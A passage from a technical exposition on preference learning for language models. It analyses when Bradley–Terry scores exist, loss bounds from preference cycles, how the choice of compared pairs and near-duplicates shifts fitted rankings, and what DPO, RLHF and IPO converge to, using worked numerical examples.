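Σ w(y,y′) P̂(y≻y′) P̂(y′≻y) [v(y) − v(y′)]².

This is never negative, so the loss is convex. It is zero only if v has the same value for both responses in every pair that raters compared. If the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, v must be constant. Any two solutions can therefore differ only by a constant added to every score.

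There may still be no finite solution, for example when one response wins every comparison. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. As Butler and Whelan state it, the estimates exist if and only if the competitors cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. A division with no games between the groups also violates the condition.

The condition is necessary because, if such a division exists, raising all the scores in the winning group by the same amount makes the recorded results between the groups more likely without changing the probabilities within each group. The likelihood can always be increased this way, so no finite scores maximise it. If the groups were never compared, the likelihood stays the same and the gap between their scores is arbitrary. Conversely, if no such division exists, raising any group of scores far above the rest makes some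 recorded upset almost impossible. The likelihood then falls towards zero, so the scores that maximise it are finite.

Equivalently, a finite solution exists when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, with each response in the chain having beaten the next at least once. Suppose that five raters judge each pair from the three-response example. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, a result that has a 77% chance if the true preference for B over C is 95%. The scores are still finite, because A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A at least once. Gölz and colleagues give a simpler condition, that every response beats every other at least once, but it is stricter than necessary and fails here because C never beat B.

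If A had also beaten C by 5 to 0, C would have no wins and its score would fall without limit. The comparison between A and B would still be informative. Butler and Whelan show how to separate the two parts of the problem:

- If chains of wins run in both directions between two competitors, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain runs in only one direction, the competitor at its start wins with a fitted probability of 1.
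- If there is no chain in either direction, the data do not determine the probability at all.

One can remove the games with certain outcomes and fit the rest as usual. For example, if A and B both beat C with probability 1, and A beats B with probability 0.6, one can remove the games against C and fit only those between A and B. Butler and Whelan warn that a standard fitting program gives no clear sign of the problem beyond converging slowly or reaching its iteration limit.

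When the condition holds, a procedure of Ford's finds the solution. It starts from any positive strengths γ = exp(r) and repeatedly replaces each one with

γ(y) ← (wins of y) / Σ n(y,y′)/[γ(y) + γ(y′)],

where n(y,y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. Starting from equal strengths for A, B and C, and using the expected wins above, the ratio of B's strength to A's is 1.125 after one round and about 1.185 after two. It converges to 1.25, the exponential of the score difference of 0.22.

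With unlimited judgements, Ford's condition holds whenever μ gives every response positive probability and no preference is unanimous, because every response then beats every other some of the time. A dataset with one judgement per prompt never meets the condition for any individual prompt. In practice, shared parameters, regularisation and early stopping keep the scores finite. A network can then approximate the pseudo-true scores only by generalising from other prompts.

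### The loss that a larger network cannot remove

The excess loss is closely related to the triangle sums. Wills and colleagues define I as the mean squared triangle sum of three responses drawn independently from μ, averaged over prompts. They prove that the smallest possible excess loss is at most I/24 if the scores are unrestricted.

The proof first bounds the divergence for a single pair with true log-odds f. As a function of the fitted difference t, KL(P‖σ(t)) has value and slope zero at t = f. Its curvature is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which never exceeds 1/4, so the divergence is at most (t − f)²/8. The score differences closest to f by least squares have a mean squared error of exactly I/3, so their mean divergence is at most I/24.

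A lower bound also holds, but it requires the probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1. If every true probability and every probability the model can produce lies between δ and 1 − δ, then the curvature is at least δ² and the excess loss is at least δ²I/6.

Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the excess loss in which the limit varies from pair to pair. For each triangle, they multiply the squared triangle sum by the smallest value of P(1 − P) among its three sides. The excess loss is at least 1/18 of the average product. The bound applies only to scores whose fitted probability for each pair is no further from 1/2 than the true one.

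The next table evaluates these bounds for a uniform μ. Two independent draws give the same response a third of the time, and such a pair adds no excess loss. The losses per pair drawn are therefore two-thirds of the losses per comparison given earlier.

| | A, B, C | Even cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Triangle sum** | 2.94 | 2.08 |
| **Mean squared triangle sum, I** | 1.93 | 0.96 |
| **Upper bound, I/24** | 0.080 | 0.040 |
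| **Actual excess loss per draw** | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| **Lower bound, Wills and colleagues** | 0.0008 | 0.018 |
| **Lower bound, Dong and colleagues** | 0.005 | 0.012 |

For the even cycle, the upper bound is within 6% of the actual loss. The lower bound of Wills and colleagues is about half of the actual loss, and most of the gap comes from replacing δ(1 − δ) with δ² in the proof. Without that simplification, the bound would be 0.036. For A, B and C, the 95% preference limits δ to 0.05, which makes the bound almost useless.

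The bound of Dong and colleagues has a different problem for A, B and C, because the maximum likelihood solution violates the restriction on the scores that they describe as mild. The fitted probability that A beats C is 0.76, further from 1/2 than the true 0.60. The value of 0.005 therefore holds only for a restricted set of scores that excludes the best-fitting ones. They also state a version of their bound in terms of the probability that three random responses form a majority cycle. That version gives zero for A, B and C, which have no majority cycle but lose more than the even cycle does.

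Some limit on the probabilities is necessary because a large triangle sum does not always mean a large loss. Small differences between near-certain probabilities become large differences in log-odds. If 99.9% of raters prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third, the triangle sum is 6.9, more than twice that of A, B and C. A Bradley–Terry model would need an even stronger preference for the first over the third, but changing that probability from 99.9% to 99.9996% has little effect on how well the model predicts judgements. Maximum likelihood fits these preferences with an excess loss of only about 0.0017 nats per comparison, one-fortieth of the loss for A, B and C.

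Wills and colleagues apply their bounds to neural networks. If the least-squares score is a sufficiently smooth function of the prompt and response, a network can approximate it. The approximation error adds a term to the upper bound. This term shrinks as the network's depth and width increase, but the I/24 term remains. For the lower bound, they clip the network's scores to a fixed range and assume that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Under these conditions, if I is non-zero, the minimum loss is positive for networks of every size.

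The shrinking term can disappear very slowly. It is proportional to (LN)^(−4s/d), where L and N measure depth and width, s is a smoothness exponent of at most 1, and d is the dimension of the input. With d = 1,000 and s = 1, doubling the width reduces the term by only 0.3%. Real networks may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not imply that the Bradley–Terry error is the only error left in networks of practical size. A separate bound covers the error from a limited number of judgements.

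They also use excess loss to bound the loss of accuracy, where accuracy is the share of judgements that the order of the scores predicts correctly. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For A, B and C, this bound is 0.37, but the actual shortfall is 0.067, because the fitted order predicts 65% of judgements correctly and the best predictor 71.7%. The scores 3, 2 and 1 would also reach 71.7%, so in this case the shortfall comes from maximising the likelihood.

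### Representation and aggregation

Dong and colleagues separate the loss caused by features that fail to distinguish some responses from the loss that remains when one score per response has to summarise the preferences. Let P̃(y≻y′) be the average of P over all pairs that look the same to the model as (y,y′). The excess loss is then exactly

average of KL(P‖P̃) + average of KL(P̃‖P̂).

The equation holds because the fitted probability P̂ is the same for all pairs the model cannot distinguish, so the second term depends on their preferences only through the average. The first term is the representation loss, called the embedding loss in the paper, and it is zero if the features distinguish every response. The second term is the aggregation loss, or agreement cost, and it is zero if some set of scores reproduces the averaged preferences.

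In the three-response example, suppose the features do not capture the small mistake that distinguishes C from B. The model can then fit the 60% preference for A over either explanation perfectly, but it has to predict an even split between B and C. With the best available scores, adding a feature that detects the mistake changes the losses per comparison of different responses as follows.

| | Representation loss | Aggregation loss | Total |
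|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C; B and C look alike** | 0.165 | 0 | 0.165 |
| **A, B, C; all distinct** | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| **Even cycle; two look alike** | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| **Even cycle; all distinct** | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

For A, B and C, the new feature creates an aggregation loss but removes a larger representation loss. It also changes the ranking, since A scores highest when the model can't tell B from C, and B scores highest when it can. In the even cycle, the extra feature doesn't improve the fit. The best scores are equal with or without it, so the whole loss moves from representation loss to aggregation loss.

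Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff: richer features reduce the representation loss but can increase the aggregation loss. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal. The decomposition supports this conclusion better for the smallest representations than for the largest. A model given more features can still compute every score it could compute before, so adding features cannot increase the smallest achievable total loss when data are unlimited, scores are unrestricted and fitting is exact.

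In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of dimensions. This could not happen with nested features and exact fitting, so it must have another cause, such as incomplete optimisation or restrictions on the scores. In the DPO experiments, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses with the same features, so the scores were not guaranteed to be the best available at each dimension. Separately, a developer with limited data may prefer fewer features because a richer model can overfit.

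## How the choice of compared pairs changes the fitted scores

Win-matching weights each opponent of a response by how often raters compare the two. Developers set these weights, often without meaning to, when they choose which candidates to generate and which pairs to show. The weights affect which scores maximum likelihood converges to, unless some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces P exactly.

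### Sampling matters only when the model is wrong

Under independent draws, the condition for response y is

Σ μ(y′) [P(y≻y′) − σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = 0.

If some score r reproduces P, every bracket is zero, so r satisfies the condition for any μ. The solution is unique up to a constant, so maximum likelihood converges to r however the developer draws the pairs. The scores of U, V and W stay at log 4, log 2 and 0 whether W makes up half of the draws or one in a hundred. The weights then affect only the precision of the estimates. The standard error of the estimated score difference between U and W is about 0.14 with 300 judgements of that pair and about 0.46 with 30.

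Chen and colleagues prove that no other preference matrix has this property: the DPO solution is the same for every μ that gives all responses positive probability if and only if P has Bradley–Terry form. For the harder direction, suppose that one set of scores satisfies the condition for every such μ. Pick two responses y and z, give each of them probability (1−ε)/2, and spread the remaining ε over the others. As ε shrinks, the condition for y approaches

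½ [P(y≻z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))] = 0.

The scores do not change with ε, so they must reproduce P(y≻z) exactly. The same argument works for every pair, so P has Bradley–Terry form.

Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and let e(y,y′) be the true probability that y is preferred to y′ minus the fitted probability. The conditions for A, B and C imply that the errors e(A,B), e(B,C) and e(C,A) are in the proportion μ(C) : μ(A) : μ(B). The model therefore fits worst on the pair that excludes the most common response. It also follows that two different sampling distributions never give the same scores, unless all the errors are zero.

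### A threshold in the three-response example

Against an opponent drawn from μ, A's win rate exceeds B's by

0.1 [μ(A) + μ(B)] − 0.35 μ(C) = 0.1 − 0.45 μ(C).

A's win probability is 0.1 higher than B's when the opponent is A or B, but 0.35 lower when the opponent is C. Their average win probabilities are therefore equal when C makes up μ(C) = 2/9 of the opponent draws. Since the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking, B ranks first when C's share is above 2/9, and A ranks first when it is below. The split of the remaining draws between A and B does not affect this threshold, and C always ranks last.

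The next table shows the fit when A and B are equally common.

| Probability of drawing C | A's score minus B's | Fitted P(A≻B) |
|---|---|---|
| **near 0** | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| **0.10** | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| **2/9** | 0 | 0.50 |
| **1/3** | −0.22 | 0.44 |
| **0.50** | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| **near 1** | −2.54 | 0.07 |

Every row describes the same population, in which 60% of raters prefer A to B. When C is rare, direct comparisons determine the gap between A and B. When almost every draw is C, the gap depends on how well A and B each do against C. The two extremes differ by 2.94, the triangle sum. For any three responses, changing the sampling can move the gap between two of them by up to the triangle sum.

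The threshold can be very low when opinion is nearly balanced. Suppose a majority of 1/2 + m prefers A to B, and B's win rate against C is higher than A's by g. Then B's fitted score overtakes A's once C's share of the draws passes m/(m+g). In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally common types of user give responses A, B and C the rewards 1, 6, 4 and 9, 3, 4. Only 50.2% of the pooled judgements favour A over B, and the threshold for C's share is about 3.7%. Raising that share from 2% to 4% therefore moves B's score above A's.

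The same paper looks for this effect in a Pew survey question on which 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Moving a fifth of the probability in a uniform sampling distribution changed which of the four answers had the highest Borda score. The paper selected this question from a larger set and used a choice model to infer pairwise preferences from each political group's answers, so the example shows that the top answer can be this sensitive under plausible opinions, but not that it usually is.

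If P satisfies strong transitivity, a response higher in the majority order does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. As Chen and colleagues point out, its Borda score is therefore at least as high under any μ. Sampling can then change the spacing of the scores but cannot reverse their order.

### Rankings that come entirely from the sampling

In the even cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 2/3. The Borda scores are

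- 1/2 + [μ(y2) − μ(y3)]/6 for y1,
- 1/2 + [μ(y3) − μ(y1)]/6 for y2,
- 1/2 + [μ(y1) − μ(y2)]/6 for y3.

Uniform sampling makes the three average win rates equal. If the developer draws y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the win rates become 0.517, 0.450 and 0.533. The fitted score of y3 is then 0.07 above that of y1 and 0.34 above that of y2, because most raters prefer y3 to y1, the response drawn most often. The model predicts that raters will prefer y3 to y2 58% of the time, but two-thirds of them prefer y2. Changing the sampling distribution μ can produce any of the six possible rankings. The preferences are symmetric across the three responses, so any ranking must come from the sampling.

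Leaving out a pair altogether has a more drastic effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) discusses a majority cycle with one of the three comparisons missing from the data. If nobody compares y3 with y1, scores of log 4, log 2 and 0 for y1, y2 and y3 fit the other two pairs perfectly and put y1 first. They also imply that y1 would beat y3 80% of the time, though it would actually lose two-thirds of the time. Omitting a different pair puts a different response first.

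Here the pair weights are not a product μ(y)μ(y′), because all three responses appear but one pair is never compared. With non-product weights, the fitted scores can also stop corresponding to win rates. Suppose A–B and B–C each make up 45% of the comparisons and A–C only 10%. This might happen if B is a revision of A, C is a revision of B, and raters mostly compare each revision with its predecessor.

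| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of comparisons won** | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.11 |
| **Fitted score, with C at 0** | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0 |

B wins more of its comparisons than A does, but A has the higher score. The ordinary Borda calculation would also put B first if μ were each response's share of appearances, because C's share is 0.275, above the 2/9 threshold. The two common pairs dominate the fit, and they put A slightly above B and B far above C. The scores therefore predict that A beats C 90% of the time. The true figure is 60%, but this large error adds little to the loss because A and C are rarely compared.

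### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often generate several versions of nearly the same answer. If raters treat these near-copies alike, they receive the same score, and they affect the other responses' scores just as giving the original more weight would.

Suppose a developer draws uniformly from a pool of A, B and C, which puts B first. Adding two near-copies of B lowers C's share from 1/3 to 1/5, and A overtakes B. Adding two near-copies of A instead has the same effect. Adding one near-copy of C instead raises C's share to 1/2 and widens B's lead over A from 0.22 to 0.60. The developer learns nothing new about what people prefer from any of these additions.

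Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formalise this concern in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any chosen tolerance, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every existing score by less than that tolerance and gives the two near-copies almost equal scores. They assume that each rater's rewards vary smoothly with a response's position in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. They also assume that the observed win frequencies equal the true probabilities, which rules out sampling noise as the cause of any change. Under these assumptions, they prove that Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood with a penalty on large scores is not robust to approximate clones.

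The researchers illustrate the theorem with a case study that uses descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored romance highest on average when trained on the original data, but art highest when trained after near-duplicates were added. The researchers acknowledge that the case study provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because it used simulated annotators and a single prompt.

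If scores must be linear functions of an embedding, the fit can reverse a unanimous preference between near-duplicates. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain a counterexample due to Ge and colleagues. Two groups of voters both prefer c′ to its near-copy c, but disagree about responses that lie further apart. The comparisons between distant responses dominate the loss and fix the direction in which the score increases. Because c lies further in that direction than c′, it gets the higher score. Unrestricted scores cannot reverse a unanimous preference if the compared responses are drawn independently and every rater has a consistent ranking. The preferred response then does at least as well as the other against every opponent, and better when the two are compared directly, so its Borda score is higher.

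### Choosing the weights deliberately

A developer might try to choose a sampling distribution that puts the right response first. Chen and colleagues prove that such a distribution exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Their proof concerns identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method from Azar and colleagues that maximises the policy's expected win rate against responses sampled from μ, minus the KL penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(B/β), where B is the Borda score, so IPO uses the Borda score itself as the reward.

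Suppose the developer draws only the Condorcet winner. It beats itself half the time by convention, and every other response beats it less than half the time, so it has the highest Borda score. Mixing in a small amount of uniform sampling gives every response positive probability without changing which one has the highest Borda score. The logistic fit ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, so this μ also gives the Condorcet winner the highest fitted score. If m is the winner's smallest margin over 1/2, drawing it with probability above 1 − 2m is always sufficient. For A this threshold is 80%, but a winner with only 51% support against some rival might have to be drawn more than 98% of the time.

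Only the ranking carries over from IPO. Even for U, V and W, where the Bradley–Terry model is correct, IPO's scores depend on the sampling. The difference between the Borda scores of U and V is 0.167 if the developer never draws W and 0.133 if almost every draw is W. The difference between their scores in the logistic fit is log 2 in both cases.

However, the developer must already know which response is the Condorcet winner, or estimate P well enough to find it. No single distribution works for every matrix, because for any fixed μ, Chen and colleagues construct a matrix whose Condorcet winner does not come first. They suggest estimating P with methods such as duelling bandits, which choose each comparison based on earlier results, but leave the details to future work. A developer who has identified the winner could also train the policy on it directly.

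If there is no Condorcet winner, one can use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every outsider by a majority. There is a mixture of its members against which every member wins at least half the time and every outsider wins less than half, so sampling mostly from this mixture ranks the whole set above the outsiders. Finding the mixture requires knowing the win probabilities within the set as well as its membership. Sometimes no μ can reproduce a complete majority order. For example, ranking the first response above the second may require drawing mostly the top responses, while ranking the third above the fourth requires drawing mostly the bottom ones.

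Developers can also change the weights after collecting the data. If the pairs came from μ, multiplying each comparison's loss by ν(y)ν(y′)/[μ(y)μ(y′)] gives the same limit as sampling from ν. This works only for pairs that raters have compared, and large multipliers on rare pairs make the estimates noisier.

Procaccia and colleagues use such a reweighted loss to deal with clones. They set the weight ν(y) to the share of the response space that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. Most of the weight given to an added near-copy therefore comes from the original. In their unit-square example, three corner points have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point close to the third corner changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-copies share the remaining 0.42. They prove that the reweighted fit is robust to approximate clones, and in the Paris experiment the average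 scores for the three topics hardly changed.

This method doesn't require knowing P, but it needs a distance between responses and a definition of the space of possible responses. Those choices can determine the winner. For A, B and C, the reweighted fit puts B first if more than 2/9 of the space lies nearest to C, and A first if less does. Robustness to clones keeps the result stable when clones are added, but the result may not agree with the majority.

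For linear scores, Hollender and Kraiczy propose controlling how the compared responses differ in embedding space. In their idealised dataset, the vector from one response's embedding to the other's has a constant length and points in every direction equally often. Under further assumptions, the fitted score then agrees with every unanimous preference, though it may still contradict a majority ordering. The developer again needs a suitable embedding but no estimate of P. They also show that polynomial scores of any fixed degree can still violate unanimous preferences, so using a more flexible score function does not replace controlling the comparisons.

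### When the policy generates the next comparisons

In many training procedures, the policy from one round generates the candidates for the next, so each fit changes the weights used in the following fit. Chen and colleagues describe this with two parameters between 0 and 1. A share λ of the draws comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed distribution π_0:

μ_t = λπ_t + (1−λ)π_0.

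The reference policy for the round is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the latest policy.

Feedback of this kind can help. In the three-response example with uniform initial sampling, a uniform reference, β = 1, λ = 1 and α = 0, the first fit puts B ahead but also lowers the probability of C, the response that gave B its advantage, to 0.13. This is below the 2/9 threshold, so the second fit puts A first, and A remains first in later rounds.

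In the even cycle, the same feedback can keep the policy from settling. With β = 0.25 and the other settings unchanged, a policy that starts slightly uneven changes as follows.

| Round | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| **2** | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| **3** | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The response that beats the current favourite gains weight until it becomes the favourite itself, and then the response that beats it begins to gain. Chen and colleagues prove that, when each response in a three-way cycle beats the next with probability 1/2 + a and both π_ref and π_0 are uniform, DPO's uniform solution is unstable if

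α² + (16/3)(aλ/β)² > 1.

For the even cycle, a is 1/6, so with α = 0 and λ = 1 the policy moves away from uniform when β is below about 0.38. The threshold for IPO is about 0.10, a quarter as large, because the logistic scores differ by four times as much as the Borda scores near an even split. If α = 1, any on-policy sampling causes instability, however large β is.

They also give conditions that guarantee convergence from every starting policy for any P. In our notation, IPO is guaranteed to converge if α + (λ/2β)‖P − 1/2‖ < 1, where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of margins can stretch a vector. The guarantee for DPO is much weaker, because it requires λ below 1 and a bound on the fitted scores, and is very hard to satisfy when some responses are rare. For the even cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1/2, it requires β to be at least 72, although the uniform policy becomes unstable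 only when β is below about 0.19.

Without cycles, repeated training can instead concentrate the policy on one response, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If α = 1, each round multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β), so t rounds are equivalent to one round with β/t. Starting from a uniform policy over U, V and W with β = 1, five rounds raise the probability of U to 0.97. If α is below 1, the policy approaches the optimum for β(1−α), so it does not collapse completely onto one response. λ has no effect here because the scores do not depend on the sampling.

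Chen and colleagues extend the collapse result to strongly transitive preferences without Bradley–Terry scores. For DPO with α = 1, they prove that the probability of the top response tends to 1 if each response does strictly better against every opponent than the response ranked just below it. With α below 1, they prove that this probability eventually exceeds a lower bound, which approaches 1 as β(1−α) shrinks. They list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, but their DPO bound does not establish this, because it gets weaker as λ rises.

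Their experiments apply the update formulas to preference matrices rather than training language models. They built 7,497 matrices from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated responses on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability. Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, raising either α or λ/β strengthened the oscillations in the 118 matrices with majority cycles and concentrated the policy further in the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The experiments excluded the other 2,455 matrices, which were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive, as is the case for the preferences over A, B and C. The cycles came from switching attributes between pairs, so their frequency does not measure how often human comparisons form cycles.

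## What DPO optimises when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

DPO minimises the Bradley–Terry loss written in terms of a policy, without fitting scores in a separate step. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, this equivalence determines what DPO converges to for every preference matrix with a finite maximum likelihood solution.

### The implicit reward equals the pseudo-true score

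Suppose the set of responses is finite and the reference policy π_ref gives each response positive probability. Let r̂ be the pseudo-true score for the chosen pair weights, and assume the comparisons connect the responses well enough for r̂ to be finite and unique up to a constant. Let L(r) be the Bradley–Terry loss of a score r with unlimited judgements, and let r_π = β log[π/π_ref] be the implicit reward of a policy π. The DPO loss of π is then L(r_π).

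No policy can have a DPO loss below L(r̂), because r̂ minimises L over all scores. One policy reaches this value:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

The implicit reward of π̂ is r̂(y) − β log Z. This differs from r̂ only by a constant, which does not affect L, so π̂ minimises the DPO loss. Any other minimiser would also have an implicit reward equal to r̂ plus a constant. Only one constant makes the probabilities sum to one, so π̂ is the only minimiser.

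The same formula gives the policy that maximises the expected value of r̂ minus the KL penalty. Two-stage RLHF, with an unrestricted reward model and exact optimisation, first fits r̂ and then finds this policy, so it gives the same result as DPO. Azar and colleagues prove this in a similar way. The argument depends on the preference matrix only through r̂, so it holds even when no score reproduces the preferences.

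The loss determines the policy only if the comparisons connect all the responses. If nobody compares C with anything, the loss determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's, and π(C) can take any value. Azar and colleagues give an example of this kind for IPO. In such cases, DPO's result depends on where training starts, and RLHF's result depends on the score the reward model happens to give C.

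### The policy for A, B and C

When the three pairs are equally common, B's pseudo-true score is 0.22 above A's and 1.35 above C's. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the DPO policy's probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 1.25 : 0.32. Other values of β give the following probabilities.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **very large** | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **1** | 0.389 | 0.486 | 0.126 |
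| **0.5** | 0.375 | 0.586 | 0.039 |
| **0.2** | 0.247 | 0.753 | 0.001 |
| **0.1** | 0.097 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| **near 0** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A gains probability at first as β falls, because a moderate penalty mainly moves probability away from C. With a still smaller β, B gets almost all the probability, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. In general, as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce. The limit is therefore sensitive to sampling. If one policy is trained with C's share of the draws just above 2/9 and another with it just below, A and B have nearly equal scores in both cases. The two policies are almost the same at β = 1, but in the limit one always produces B and the other always produces A.

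In the even cycle with equally common pairs, the pseudo-true scores are equal. The implicit reward is then constant, and DPO returns π_ref for every β. Training starts at π_ref, where the gradient of the exact loss is zero, so the policy doesn't change. With a finite sample, the fitted scores differ slightly by chance, and a small β magnifies these differences in the policy.

Azar and colleagues report a four-response example that seems to contradict the identity, but their result cannot be a property of the exact DPO minimum with equal pair weights. Raters prefer y4 to each of the other three responses 75% of the time. They prefer y1 to y2 99% of the time, but to y3 and y4 only 25% of the time. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the paper reports that DPO favours y1 while IPO favours y4, and it attributes DPO's choice to the 99% preference. Over one comparison of each pair, y4 wins 2.25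 times on average and y1 wins 1.49 times. Matching these expected wins gives y4 a score about 0.85 above y1's, so at β = 0.1 the exact DPO minimum makes y4 thousands of times more likely than y1. The reported result may come from the labels sampled for the experiment or from incomplete optimisation.

### The loss orders ratios, not probabilities

The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, so a response can have the highest implicit reward and still be unlikely. For example, the responses U, V and W fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly with strengths 4, 2 and 1. If the reference policy favours the weaker responses and β = 1, the exact DPO solution is as follows.

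| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| **π_ref** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **DPO policy π** | 0.235 | 0.471 | 0.294 |
| **π/π_ref** | 2.35 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The ratios are in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1, as they should be. But the policy produces V twice as often as U, even though two-thirds of raters prefer U to V.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* builds an objection to DPO on cases like this one. The paper assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true and argues that DPO's derivation needs a further condition, namely that the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response y_w a higher probability than its rival y_l. This condition holds when

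log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β.

The paper's main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for every pair in the data.

For U and V, the left side is log(0.10/0.40) ≈ −1.39 and the right side is −0.69, so the inequality fails. But DPO and RLHF still return the same policy, the one in the table. Replacing the reward difference with a difference of log-ratios is algebra, and it gives σ(log 2.35 − log 1.18) = σ(log 2) = 2/3, exactly the observed preference. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore false as a claim about the policies that minimise the two objectives.

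The proof above assumes an unrestricted policy class and a finite pseudo-true score, but it doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. The 2026 paper does, and it adds a condition about whether the optimum ranks responses as people do. The even cycle violates the Bradley–Terry assumption, and U, V and W violate the ranking condition, but DPO and exact RLHF agree in both cases.

The paper does identify a real limitation. It defines an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have moved towards the preferred response but still give it less probability than the other response. DPO can lower its loss while staying in this region. The paper acknowledges that RLHF can too, because the KL penalty discourages reversing a strong tendency of the reference policy. In the example, the exact optimum for U and V lies inside the region. The paper's remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization,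 changes the objective by adding constraints that push the policy towards the human ranking. This may be worthwhile if the ranking matters more than staying near the reference.

### Two ways to measure accuracy on preference pairs

Accuracy can be measured using either ratios or probabilities. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives it the higher probability. For the majority preferences among U, V and W, the policy above has a reward accuracy of 3/3 but a ranking accuracy of 1/3. The reference policy ranks all three pairs wrongly. Lowering β below 0.86 would correct the ranking of U and W, and lowering it below 0.5 would also correct the ranking of U and V.

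Ranking accuracy can also be higher than reward accuracy. Suppose the pairs among A, B and C are still equally common, but the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At β = 1, the DPO policy gives them 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07. This order matches the majority preference in every pair, but the implicit reward still puts B above A, so reward accuracy is only 2/3. B becomes more probable than A only when β is below 0.20.

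Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy for language models of that time. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The researchers compared these figures with the accuracy of an exact optimum. If a share α of raters prefers y_w and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum satisfies

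π(y_w)/π(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] × [α/(1−α)]^(1/β).

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, the fitted preference probability replaces α. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the second factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is a difference of 13.9 in log-probability. A difference in length can easily outweigh this, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

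On one dataset, Zephyr 7B DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42%, or 54% after adjusting for length, whereas the formula gave an ideal accuracy between 90% and 100%, depending on β. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers replaced unanimous shares with values just below one. With that replacement, even a few raters who all agree produce very large odds, which pushes the ideal accuracy towards 100%.

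When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on the Anthropic dialogues reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. To correct a pair whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by c in the wrong direction, training must reduce the loss on that pair to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, that loss is 0.127 for c = 20 and 0.007 for c = 50, compared with 0.693 at the start.

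Chen, Malladi and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings, and they consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users receive samples from π, not from π/π_ref. But low ranking accuracy does not by itself show that training failed, since a model that exactly optimises the objective can also have low ranking accuracy. High ranking accuracy does not guarantee better text either. In their Pythia experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses) rose together early in training. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

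### When the policy class is too small

DPO's implicit reward equals the pseudo-true score only if the policy class is unrestricted. A real network's policy class is restricted, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that this restriction causes errors even when the Bradley–Terry model is true and judgements are unlimited. DPO still minimises the weighted KL divergence between true and fitted preferences, but only over the implicit rewards that the class can express. If the class cannot express the true score, the result depends on n(y,y′), the number of times each pair was compared.

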